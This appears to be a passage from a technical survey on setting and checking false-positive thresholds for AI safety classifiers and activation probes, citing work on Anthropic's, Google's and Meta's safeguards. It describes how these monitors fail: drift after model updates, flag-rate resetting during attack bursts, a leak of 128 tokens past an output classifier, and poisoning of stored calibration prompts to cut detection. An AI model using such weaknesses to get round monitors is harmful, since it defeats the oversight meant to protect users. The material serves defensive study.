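Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, got a less favourable result for separate thresholds. They used data from a Pew Research Center survey to predict how 4,591 Americans answered a five-level question about the expected effects of AI. For each person, a conformal method produced a set of possible answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. The trial therefore measured coverage, the share of sets that contain the true answer, rather than the FPR. They divided people into twelve groups by race and education, with between 32 and 355 people per group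 in the calibration set, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits.

With Rafe and Das's best predictor and one pooled threshold, the gap in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points. Separate thresholds widened the gap to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger. Thresholds shrunk towards the pooled one, with n₀ = 50, gave a gap of 13.3 points, barely an improvement. Rafe and Das attribute these results to the small groups, whose thresholds depend on a few people and so vary a lot between splits.

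The gap is a harsh measure, however, because it penalizes too much coverage as well as too little, and much of it is noise in the test. In a test group of 32 people whose true coverage is 90%, measured coverage has a standard error of about five points. When Rafe and Das averaged each group over all the splits before comparing them, the range under the pooled threshold was only 5.6 points. Separate thresholds also raised coverage for Black college graduates, the group that needed it most, from 86.7% to 92.5%. That is a success for an operator who wants to keep every source's FPR below a limit. The extra caution in other small groups reduces detection but does not violate the limit.

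Survey researchers weight each respondent so that the sample matches the population. When Rafe and Das used these weights to set the separate thresholds, overall coverage fell to 89.8% and the gap grew to 17.7 points. Weighting reduces a sample's effective size, and the small groups already had few respondents.

### When one odd source sets the threshold

With the shared maximum, one unusual source can set the threshold for all sources and reduce detection everywhere. To see how large the loss can be, suppose there are five equal sources. Scores for negative examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in four of them, and are one point higher in the fifth. Attack scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in every source, and the operator has enough data to find each threshold exactly. For a 1% target, the results are as follows.

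| Rule | FPR in the odd source | FPR in the other four | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.9% | 0.28% | 59% |
| Shared maximum | 1.0% | 0.04% | 37% |
| Separate thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75% in the four, 37% in the odd one |

With a single threshold, the FPR on the four ordinary sources is far below what the operator would accept, and the classifier misses half of the attacks it could have caught there. Separate thresholds confine this loss of detection to the unusual source, so they are much better when the system knows where an input comes from.

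Sampling error raises the shared maximum even when no source is odd. Suppose all five sources are identical and each has the minimum of 299 negatives. The shared maximum is then the highest of 1,495 scores, with an expected FPR of 0.07%. If the operator had known the sources were alike and pooled them, they could have used the ninth-highest score under the ranked-score rule, with an expected FPR of 0.60%. Collecting more negatives from each source reduces the effect of sampling error, but not the effect of a truly odd source.

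*CrisisFake* addressed this objection in how it built its calibration set from 42 disasters. Its test data gave small events a substantial share, but its calibration data sampled events roughly in proportion to size, because equal treatment could have let unusual small events influence the thresholds too much. It weighted the calibration data only so that each group of four related texts counted once on each side, human and AI-written. The thresholds therefore mostly reflect the large disasters, and people posting about a small one have no assurance about their own false-positive rate.

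The objection is strong when the odd source matters little, but it is weaker than it seems because the operator can set different targets for different sources. Gao mentions that different suites could be given different limits in advance. In the calculation above, raising the odd source's target to 5% and leaving the others at 1% lowers the shared threshold enough to raise detection from 37% to 64%. The proof still works because one source's required threshold is still the highest. The looser target also reduces the number of negatives the odd source needs from 299 to 59. If that source makes up 2% of traffic, a 5% FPR there adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

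An operator can't look at the scores, see which source is setting the threshold and drop it, because the proof relies on a list of sources that doesn't depend on the data. If the operator removes whichever source scored highest, the hardest remaining source may be the one whose sample happened to score low. To be free to drop sources afterwards, the operator has to divide δ by the number of sources, as for separate thresholds. It is also worth reading the few highest-scoring prompts from the odd source before dropping it, because a couple of mislabelled attacks would also make it set the threshold.

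### Sources that are not in the calibration set

We can't infer anything from these rules about a source the operator has never sampled, such as a new customer, unless we assume that it is exchangeable with the old ones. This means treating all the sources as if the operator had drawn them at random from the same population.

Suppose the operator knows the required threshold of each of K sources exactly, from unlimited negatives. The new source has a required threshold too. Under exchangeability, each of the K + 1 sources is equally likely to have the highest, so the new source needs a higher threshold than all the known ones with probability

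1/(K + 1).

With five known sources, the chance that a new source needs a higher threshold is 1 in 6, or possibly lower if ties can occur. Collecting a million more negatives from the same five sources wouldn't change this, because the formula doesn't include the number of negatives per source. If five new sources arrive, the chance that at least one needs a higher threshold is 1 in 2. Reducing the risk for a single new source to 5% takes 19 known sources.

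When negatives are limited, the operator also has to allow for sampling error in the known sources. The shared maximum threshold fails on a new source only if that source is harder than all the known ones or if the threshold for the hardest known source was estimated too low. With five known sources and 95% confidence, the probability of failure is at most 1/6 + 5%, or 21.7%.

The 1 in 6 is the chance that the new source's FPR exceeds the target, whether by a little or a lot. If all sources are nearly alike, the new one may need only a slightly higher threshold and have an FPR of 1.1% instead of 1%.

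Hierarchical conformal methods provide a guarantee on the average instead. They treat each source as one observation. Let fₖ be the share of source k's negatives that raise an alarm at some threshold. Conformal risk control, applied to sources instead of prompts, accepts the threshold if

(f₁ + … + f_K + 1)/(K + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for a new source whose negatives all raise alarms. If the sources are exchangeable, the new source's FPR is then at most α on average over draws of sources. Even when no calibration negative raises an alarm, the left-hand side is 1/(K + 1), so with five sources the target cannot be lower than 16.7%, and a 1% target requires at least 99 sources.

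For new sources, then, the number of sources sampled matters much more than the number of prompts. An operator with 100 prompts from 100 different customers can set the threshold at the highest score and expect an FPR of 0.99% on a prompt from a new customer. If the prompts come from only five customers, the lowest FPR the operator can claim is 16.7%, whether there are 100 prompts or 100,000. These rates are averages over customers, and the FPR for an individual customer may be much higher.

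Exchangeability is an optimistic assumption here. Operators usually sample the sources that are easy to reach, such as public datasets, existing customers and their own staff. A new customer in another country or industry isn't a random draw from the same population, so the true risk could be well above 1 in 6.

### Leaving one source out

An operator can get some evidence of how a threshold will perform on a new source by setting it on all sources but one, counting the false alarms on the source left out, and repeating this for each source. The classifier should not have trained on the source left out, since the earlier experiments with held-out datasets showed that training on a source can greatly lower its FPR.

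For the shared maximum, the number of sources that fail this check is almost meaningless. When the threshold is the highest score in the remaining sources, only the source with the overall highest score can raise an alarm. If there are no ties, it always does, so exactly one of five sources will fail however similar they are.

The size of the failure is more useful. In the running example, suppose the operator leaves out the source with the top score of 0.97. Its false alarms are the prompts that score above everything in the other four sources. If the five sources are alike, there will be two or more false alarms 19% of the time and three or more only 3.5% of the time. Three false alarms out of 20 prompts would therefore be fair evidence that this source is different, but one would be no evidence.

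Shahid used a leave-one-out check to choose how strongly to shrink the hospitals' thresholds. The held-out hospital contributed nothing to the pooled estimate but still used its own calibration patients. The check therefore measures how well a hospital with its own data can also use the others' data, not what happens at a hospital with no data. Shahid selected n₀ = 19 partly by its results on the test patients, so its score of 2.7 failing hospitals is probably a little optimistic.

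*CrisisFake* reports a larger test, with thresholds set on data from 42 disasters and tested on nine others. It calibrated 15 detector configurations for a 5% FPR, including one released detector for social media. On the new disasters, the FPRs ranged from 1.4% to 6.7%, and three of the 15 exceeded 5%. This is fairly reassuring, although all 15 detectors scored the same texts, so their FPRs may rise or fall together. The published rates are also averages over the nine disasters, so the FPR on one disaster could be much higher, as with the security engineers.

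### When scores change within a source

Knowing an input's source does not help if the scores within that source have changed since calibration. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested this with four open language models answering multiple-choice questions. As in the survey trial, the method produced a set of possible answers with a target of 90% coverage, so the results concern coverage, not false alarms. Hu and Su calibrated the method on answers the models gave alone, then tested it when the models could see messages from other agents that all endorsed the same wrong answer. The questions were of the same kind, but the models gave the correct answer a lower probability when they could see the messages.

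With one threshold for all four models, overall coverage fell to 73.9%, although Llama-3.1-8B's coverage was 99.3%. When answering alone, the other three models gave the correct answer almost no probability on 12% to 21% of questions, compared with 1.7% for Llama. This lowered the shared threshold so much that Llama's correct answers nearly always passed. With its own threshold, Llama's coverage was about 72%.

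Separate thresholds raised coverage for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 34% to 61%. Mistral-7B reached about 74%, and only Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. Three of the four models missed the target even with thresholds calibrated on their own answers. At a 95% target, separate thresholds came closer but still fell short, with coverage of roughly 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral.

When all sources share a threshold set by the maximum across them, a source with low scores has a wide margin below it, so its scores may drift upwards without causing extra false alarms. A separate threshold catches more attacks in that source but leaves no such margin, so the FPR rises as soon as the scores do. An operator who switches from a shared threshold to separate ones therefore has more reason to keep collecting fresh negatives from each source.

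Hu and Su restored coverage to 90% by combining the four models into one predictor and calibrating it on answers given while the misleading messages were visible. The sets grew from an average of 2.4 answers to 3.1 out of a possible four, so coverage recovered mainly because the sets ruled out fewer answers. This approach also required calibration data from the changed conditions, which an operator is unlikely to have before the change occurs.

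## How operators of deployed classifiers set and check thresholds

A company that runs a classifier on live traffic can collect new scores daily, but few of those requests have labels. Companies therefore often report rates that need no labels, which readers can easily mistake for the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The flag rate is the share of all inputs, including harmful ones, that the classifier flags. The refusal rate is the share of all requests, also including harmful ones, that the system declines to answer, and it can include refusals made by the model rather than the classifier.

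### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards, in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output as it is generated. A prototype designed mainly to catch attacks refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot.

For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, they tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on the FPR. It could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat queries and 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, and it could be at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. This is like using a shared threshold with a different target for each source, but without a margin for sampling error. The description of the search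 doesn't include the number of prompts or a confidence level.

They then ran the system on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model, or 19 conversations. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the exact 95% interval is 0.23% to 0.59%. Subtracting the unguarded model's refusals brings the figure closer to an FPR, but nobody labelled the conversations, so some of the 19 may have been correct refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

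Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.38% with the 0.05% flag rate of their 2026 system, but the earlier figure is per conversation and theirs is per query. If a conversation contains five queries and flags are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query becomes 0.25% per conversation. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but used far more computing power.

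They do not report the number of queries behind these rates, an uncertainty interval for any rate, or the share of flagged queries that were harmful. The main text attributes the 0.05% to a month-long trial in December 2025, but a figure caption attributes all the production rates to the first week after deployment.

The older design and one of the intermediate ones had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so both refused less of Anthropic's traffic than of WildChat. On other traffic, the rate can be higher than on WildChat. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets thresholds that flag 1% of a pool of WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flag 2.0% to 3.6% of a pool built with the same filters from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Thresholds that flag 1% of the LMSYS pool flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat pool.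 With its threshold changed this way, a linear probe let through 326 of 344 test requests, up from 270.

### Google's and Meta's classifiers

The Google DeepMind researchers behind *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* set no target FPR. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, where one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts costs as much as ten points of missed attacks. This is equivalent to maximising

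TPR − 10 · FPR,

a weighted version of the Youden statistic. A threshold that flags nothing scores zero, so the chosen threshold's FPR on the validation data can be at most a tenth of its TPR. The rule therefore caps the FPR at 10%, and anything better depends on the classifier.

The ordinary prompts include user traffic with personal details removed, which the researchers presume to be benign because it is unrelated to cyberattacks. On short coding prompts, the probes' FPRs ranged from 0.1% to 1.9%, with 0.7% for the probe selected for further study. That probe flagged 6.7% of a harder set of harmless security questions, labelled by cybersecurity experts. On very long prompts, which were absent from the validation data, the probes' FPRs ranged from zero to 82%.

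The main results have no error bars, but every FPR reported for harmless multi-turn conversations about security is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's 11.5% represents seven false alarms, with an exact 95% interval of 4.7% to 22.2%. Google DeepMind says the work informed its deployed probes, but these rates are for research versions on test sets.

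Developers outside Meta can run its Prompt Guard 2 classifier themselves, so they need to choose a threshold for their own traffic. Fomin compared the classifier with activation probes at matched false-positive rates on benign data. This allows a fair comparison of detection, but it doesn't show the false-positive rate at any threshold Meta recommends.

### What a flag rate reveals

If π is the harmful share of inputs, then

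flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The harmful inputs' contribution cannot be negative, so

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − π).

When attacks are rare, the flag rate is a good upper bound on the FPR. If a service flags 0.05% of its queries, the FPR can be no higher than 0.0505%, even if 1% of the queries are harmful. The true FPR may be much lower. If 0.05% of queries are harmful and the classifier catches them all, the FPR is zero.

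An operator can estimate a deployed classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) by reviewing a random sample of its alarms. If a share h of the alarms is harmless, the FPR is h times the flag rate, divided by 1 − π, where π is the share of all queries that are harmful. A service with a million queries a day and a flag rate of 0.05% has 500 alarms a day. If reviewers find that 120 of 200 sampled alarms are harmless and π is close to zero, the estimated FPR is 0.03%. Labelling 200 queries drawn from all traffic would be nearly useless, because at that FPR the sample would contain a false alarm only about 6% of the time.

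When labelled negatives are scarce, operators can also use unlabelled traffic to set the threshold. If an operator is confident that at most 5% of requests are harmful, keeping the flag rate below 0.95% keeps the FPR below 1%. The ranked-score rule needs 314 random requests to do this at 95% confidence, compared with 299 labelled negatives. This method detects fewer harmful requests, because those in the sample raise the threshold. If 5% of requests are harmful, a threshold that flags 0.95% of traffic catches at most 19% of them, however good the classifier is.

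By the same arithmetic, an operator who keeps adjusting a threshold to hold the flag rate steady can miss most of the attacks in a burst. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every day to flag 1% of traffic. On a normal day, 0.1% of requests are harmful and the classifier catches 80% of them, so the FPR is 0.92%. Then a burst of attacks raises the harmful share to 5%. At the old threshold, the flag rate would rise to 4.9% with no change in the FPR. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the flag rate back to 1%, the classifier can catch at most 20% of the attacks.

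### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live traffic but cannot block anything. This lets operators test the threshold on the kind of traffic it will apply to without inconveniencing users. The December 2025 trial of Anthropic's system was silent, so its 0.05% figure is the share of queries the system would have refused.

A large service can quickly collect enough queries for such a trial. Suppose the true flag rate is 0.05% and the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%. With 10,000 queries and the expected five alarms, the upper bound is 0.105%, which is just too high. With 20,000 queries and ten alarms, it is 0.085%. At a million queries a day, 20,000 take about half an hour to arrive. Operators still have reason to run the trial for weeks, because a half-hour sample can miss users who come at other times, such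 as at night or on weekends.

A silent trial does not test blocking. While testing their prototype, Sharma and colleagues found an error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. A silent trial could not have exposed this error because it doesn't block anything. Silent trials also don't show how users react to a refusal. Someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it several times and trigger more false positives, which would raise the FPR per query after launch.

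### Scores with a fixed meaning

Retraining a classifier usually changes its scores, so a threshold of 0.91 may flag 1% of negatives in one release and 3% in the next. Berlin addresses this problem with a method, developed at Cisco AI Defense, that converts each release's raw scores to a scale on which each value corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate.

| Threshold on the fixed scale | Intended FPR |
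|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

For each release, the method sorts the benign scores and assigns an FPR to each one. The k-th highest of n scores gets

(k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365),

which is close to the median of the Beta distribution for that rank. The highest score gets the exact median, 1 − 0.5^(1/n). The method then joins these points into a curve that gives a raw score for any FPR, reads off the curve at about 10,000 FPRs spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and pairs each raw score with its value on the fixed scale. The company ships only the resulting conversion from raw to fixed scores, a file of less than 200 kilobytes. A customer who blocks at 0.50 can keep that setting through every update.

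Berlin tested the method on credit-card transactions, not safety traffic. The 0.01% threshold discussed earlier came from this test. For targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the realised FPRs were very close, at 10.05%, 1.02% and 0.1005%. But he had 59,706 benign transactions to fit on. The test also covered only one split and one version of the detector, so it does not show that the scale stays stable when the detector is retrained.

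The paper is also inconsistent about the lowest target FPR. According to its limitations section, 24 of the 59,706 transactions tie for the highest score, so the FPR on them jumps from zero to 0.04%. But its results section lists an FPR of 0.01% on the same transactions, or about six false positives, which is impossible if those 24 scores are tied.

Because the method aims for the median, about half of its thresholds will have a true FPR above the target. For a 0.1% target with 59,706 negatives, it places the threshold at about the 60th-highest score. To be 95% confident that the true FPR is no higher than the target, an operator would need to use the 47th-highest score.

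Below the lowest FPR that the sample supports, the method extends a straight line through the two highest scores. Suppose an operator with 100 prompts has top scores of 0.93 and 0.91. The method assigns them FPRs of 0.69% and 1.68%, and the line puts the threshold for a 0.1% FPR at 0.942. A straight line implies that the tail stops abruptly just beyond the highest score. If the tail through the same two points is exponential instead, the true FPR at 0.942 is about 0.4%, four times the target. If the top score is 0.97 instead of 0.93, the line passes 1 before it reaches 0.1%, and the method caps the threshold at 1.

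Berlin advises operators to collect more benign data instead of relying on this extrapolation. But the customer sees a complete scale whatever the sample size, so a score of 0.85 looks as trustworthy as a score of 0.30, although even his 59,706 transactions would on average contain fewer than one scoring above 0.85. A vendor could avoid this false impression by publishing the lowest FPR that each release's data supports.

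### After a model update

A probe reads the internal activations of the model it guards, so updating that model can change the scores of an unchanged probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze them, and retested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

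Duan also recorded detection at a 1% FPR. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss in detection was 10 percentage points. That figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 negatives, so one or two of them determine the threshold. Duan does not report the FPR that results if the operator keeps the old threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% FPR, replaced the model with a later public version, and scored the same prompts again. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.006, so an operator who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the increase in false positives.

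A company that runs a chatbot is more likely to replace one chat model with another. Shire and Kim tested four such releases.

| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of before | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.25 | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% |

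The AUROC changed by less than 0.005 in all four cases. The Mistral update is the most worrying because users would see fewer false alarms and have no reason to complain, while the probe missed 63.5% of attacks instead of 26.2%. Part of the change for Llama and Qwen may come from new default instructions to the model rather than new weights.

An operator who has kept the calibration prompts can easily check and reset the threshold after a model update. Scoring the prompts with the updated model and counting the alarms detected 94% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts then brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels. These are averages over many random splits. After a single reset, the FPR exceeds a 1% target 46% of the time,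 and its 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, so an operator who wants 95% confidence should apply the ranked-score rule to the new scores.

Duan recommends a different repair, which maps the new model's activations back to the old model's and leaves the probe alone. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged cases Duan tried it on, but Shire and Kim found that it often left the FPR wrong. With one version of the mapping, the FPR was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they tested.

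Operators can also reset the threshold on unlabelled traffic by choosing one that flags the same share of requests as the old threshold did. This worked when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, and when it rose to 25%, they caught 4% to 7%. These results are close to the limits given by the flag-rate formula. A threshold that flags about 1.4% of traffic can catch at most 28% of harmful prompts when they make up 5% of requests, and at most 6% when they make up 25%.

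Stored prompts avoid this problem as long as nobody tampers with them. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the classifier caught less than 2% of attacks at the reset threshold.

### Checking again and again

An operator who tests a threshold every week will eventually get a misleading result. In the earlier test for a 1% target, a threshold passes if none of 299 new negatives raises an alarm. A threshold with a true FPR of 2% passes a single test only 0.24% of the time. But if the operator retries the same threshold every week and adopts it the first time it passes, it has a 12% chance of being adopted within a year. For a threshold with a true FPR just above 1%, the chance is about 93%.

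To keep the total risk at 5%, the operator can divide δ by the number of planned tests. For 52 tests, this raises the minimum for each from 299 negatives to 692. An operator with no end date can allow a 2.5% risk in the first test and halve it for each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs 368 negatives, and each later test needs about 69 more than the one before. Each test needs new negatives, because testing a threshold on the data used to adjust it can make its false-positive rate look lower than it is.

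A worse error can arise when the classifier's own decisions determine which examples the operator keeps. Suppose an operator treats every request that passed the classifier as benign, and each month resets the threshold to flag 1% of those requests. The requests already blocked are missing from the data, so each reset blocks 1% of what remained. After k rounds, counting the original threshold as the first, the true FPR is

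1 − 0.99^k,

which is 11.4% after a year of monthly rounds. Every month's figures would show a rate of 1%. To prevent this, the operator has to draw the calibration sample from all requests, including those the classifier blocked, and have people label the blocked ones.
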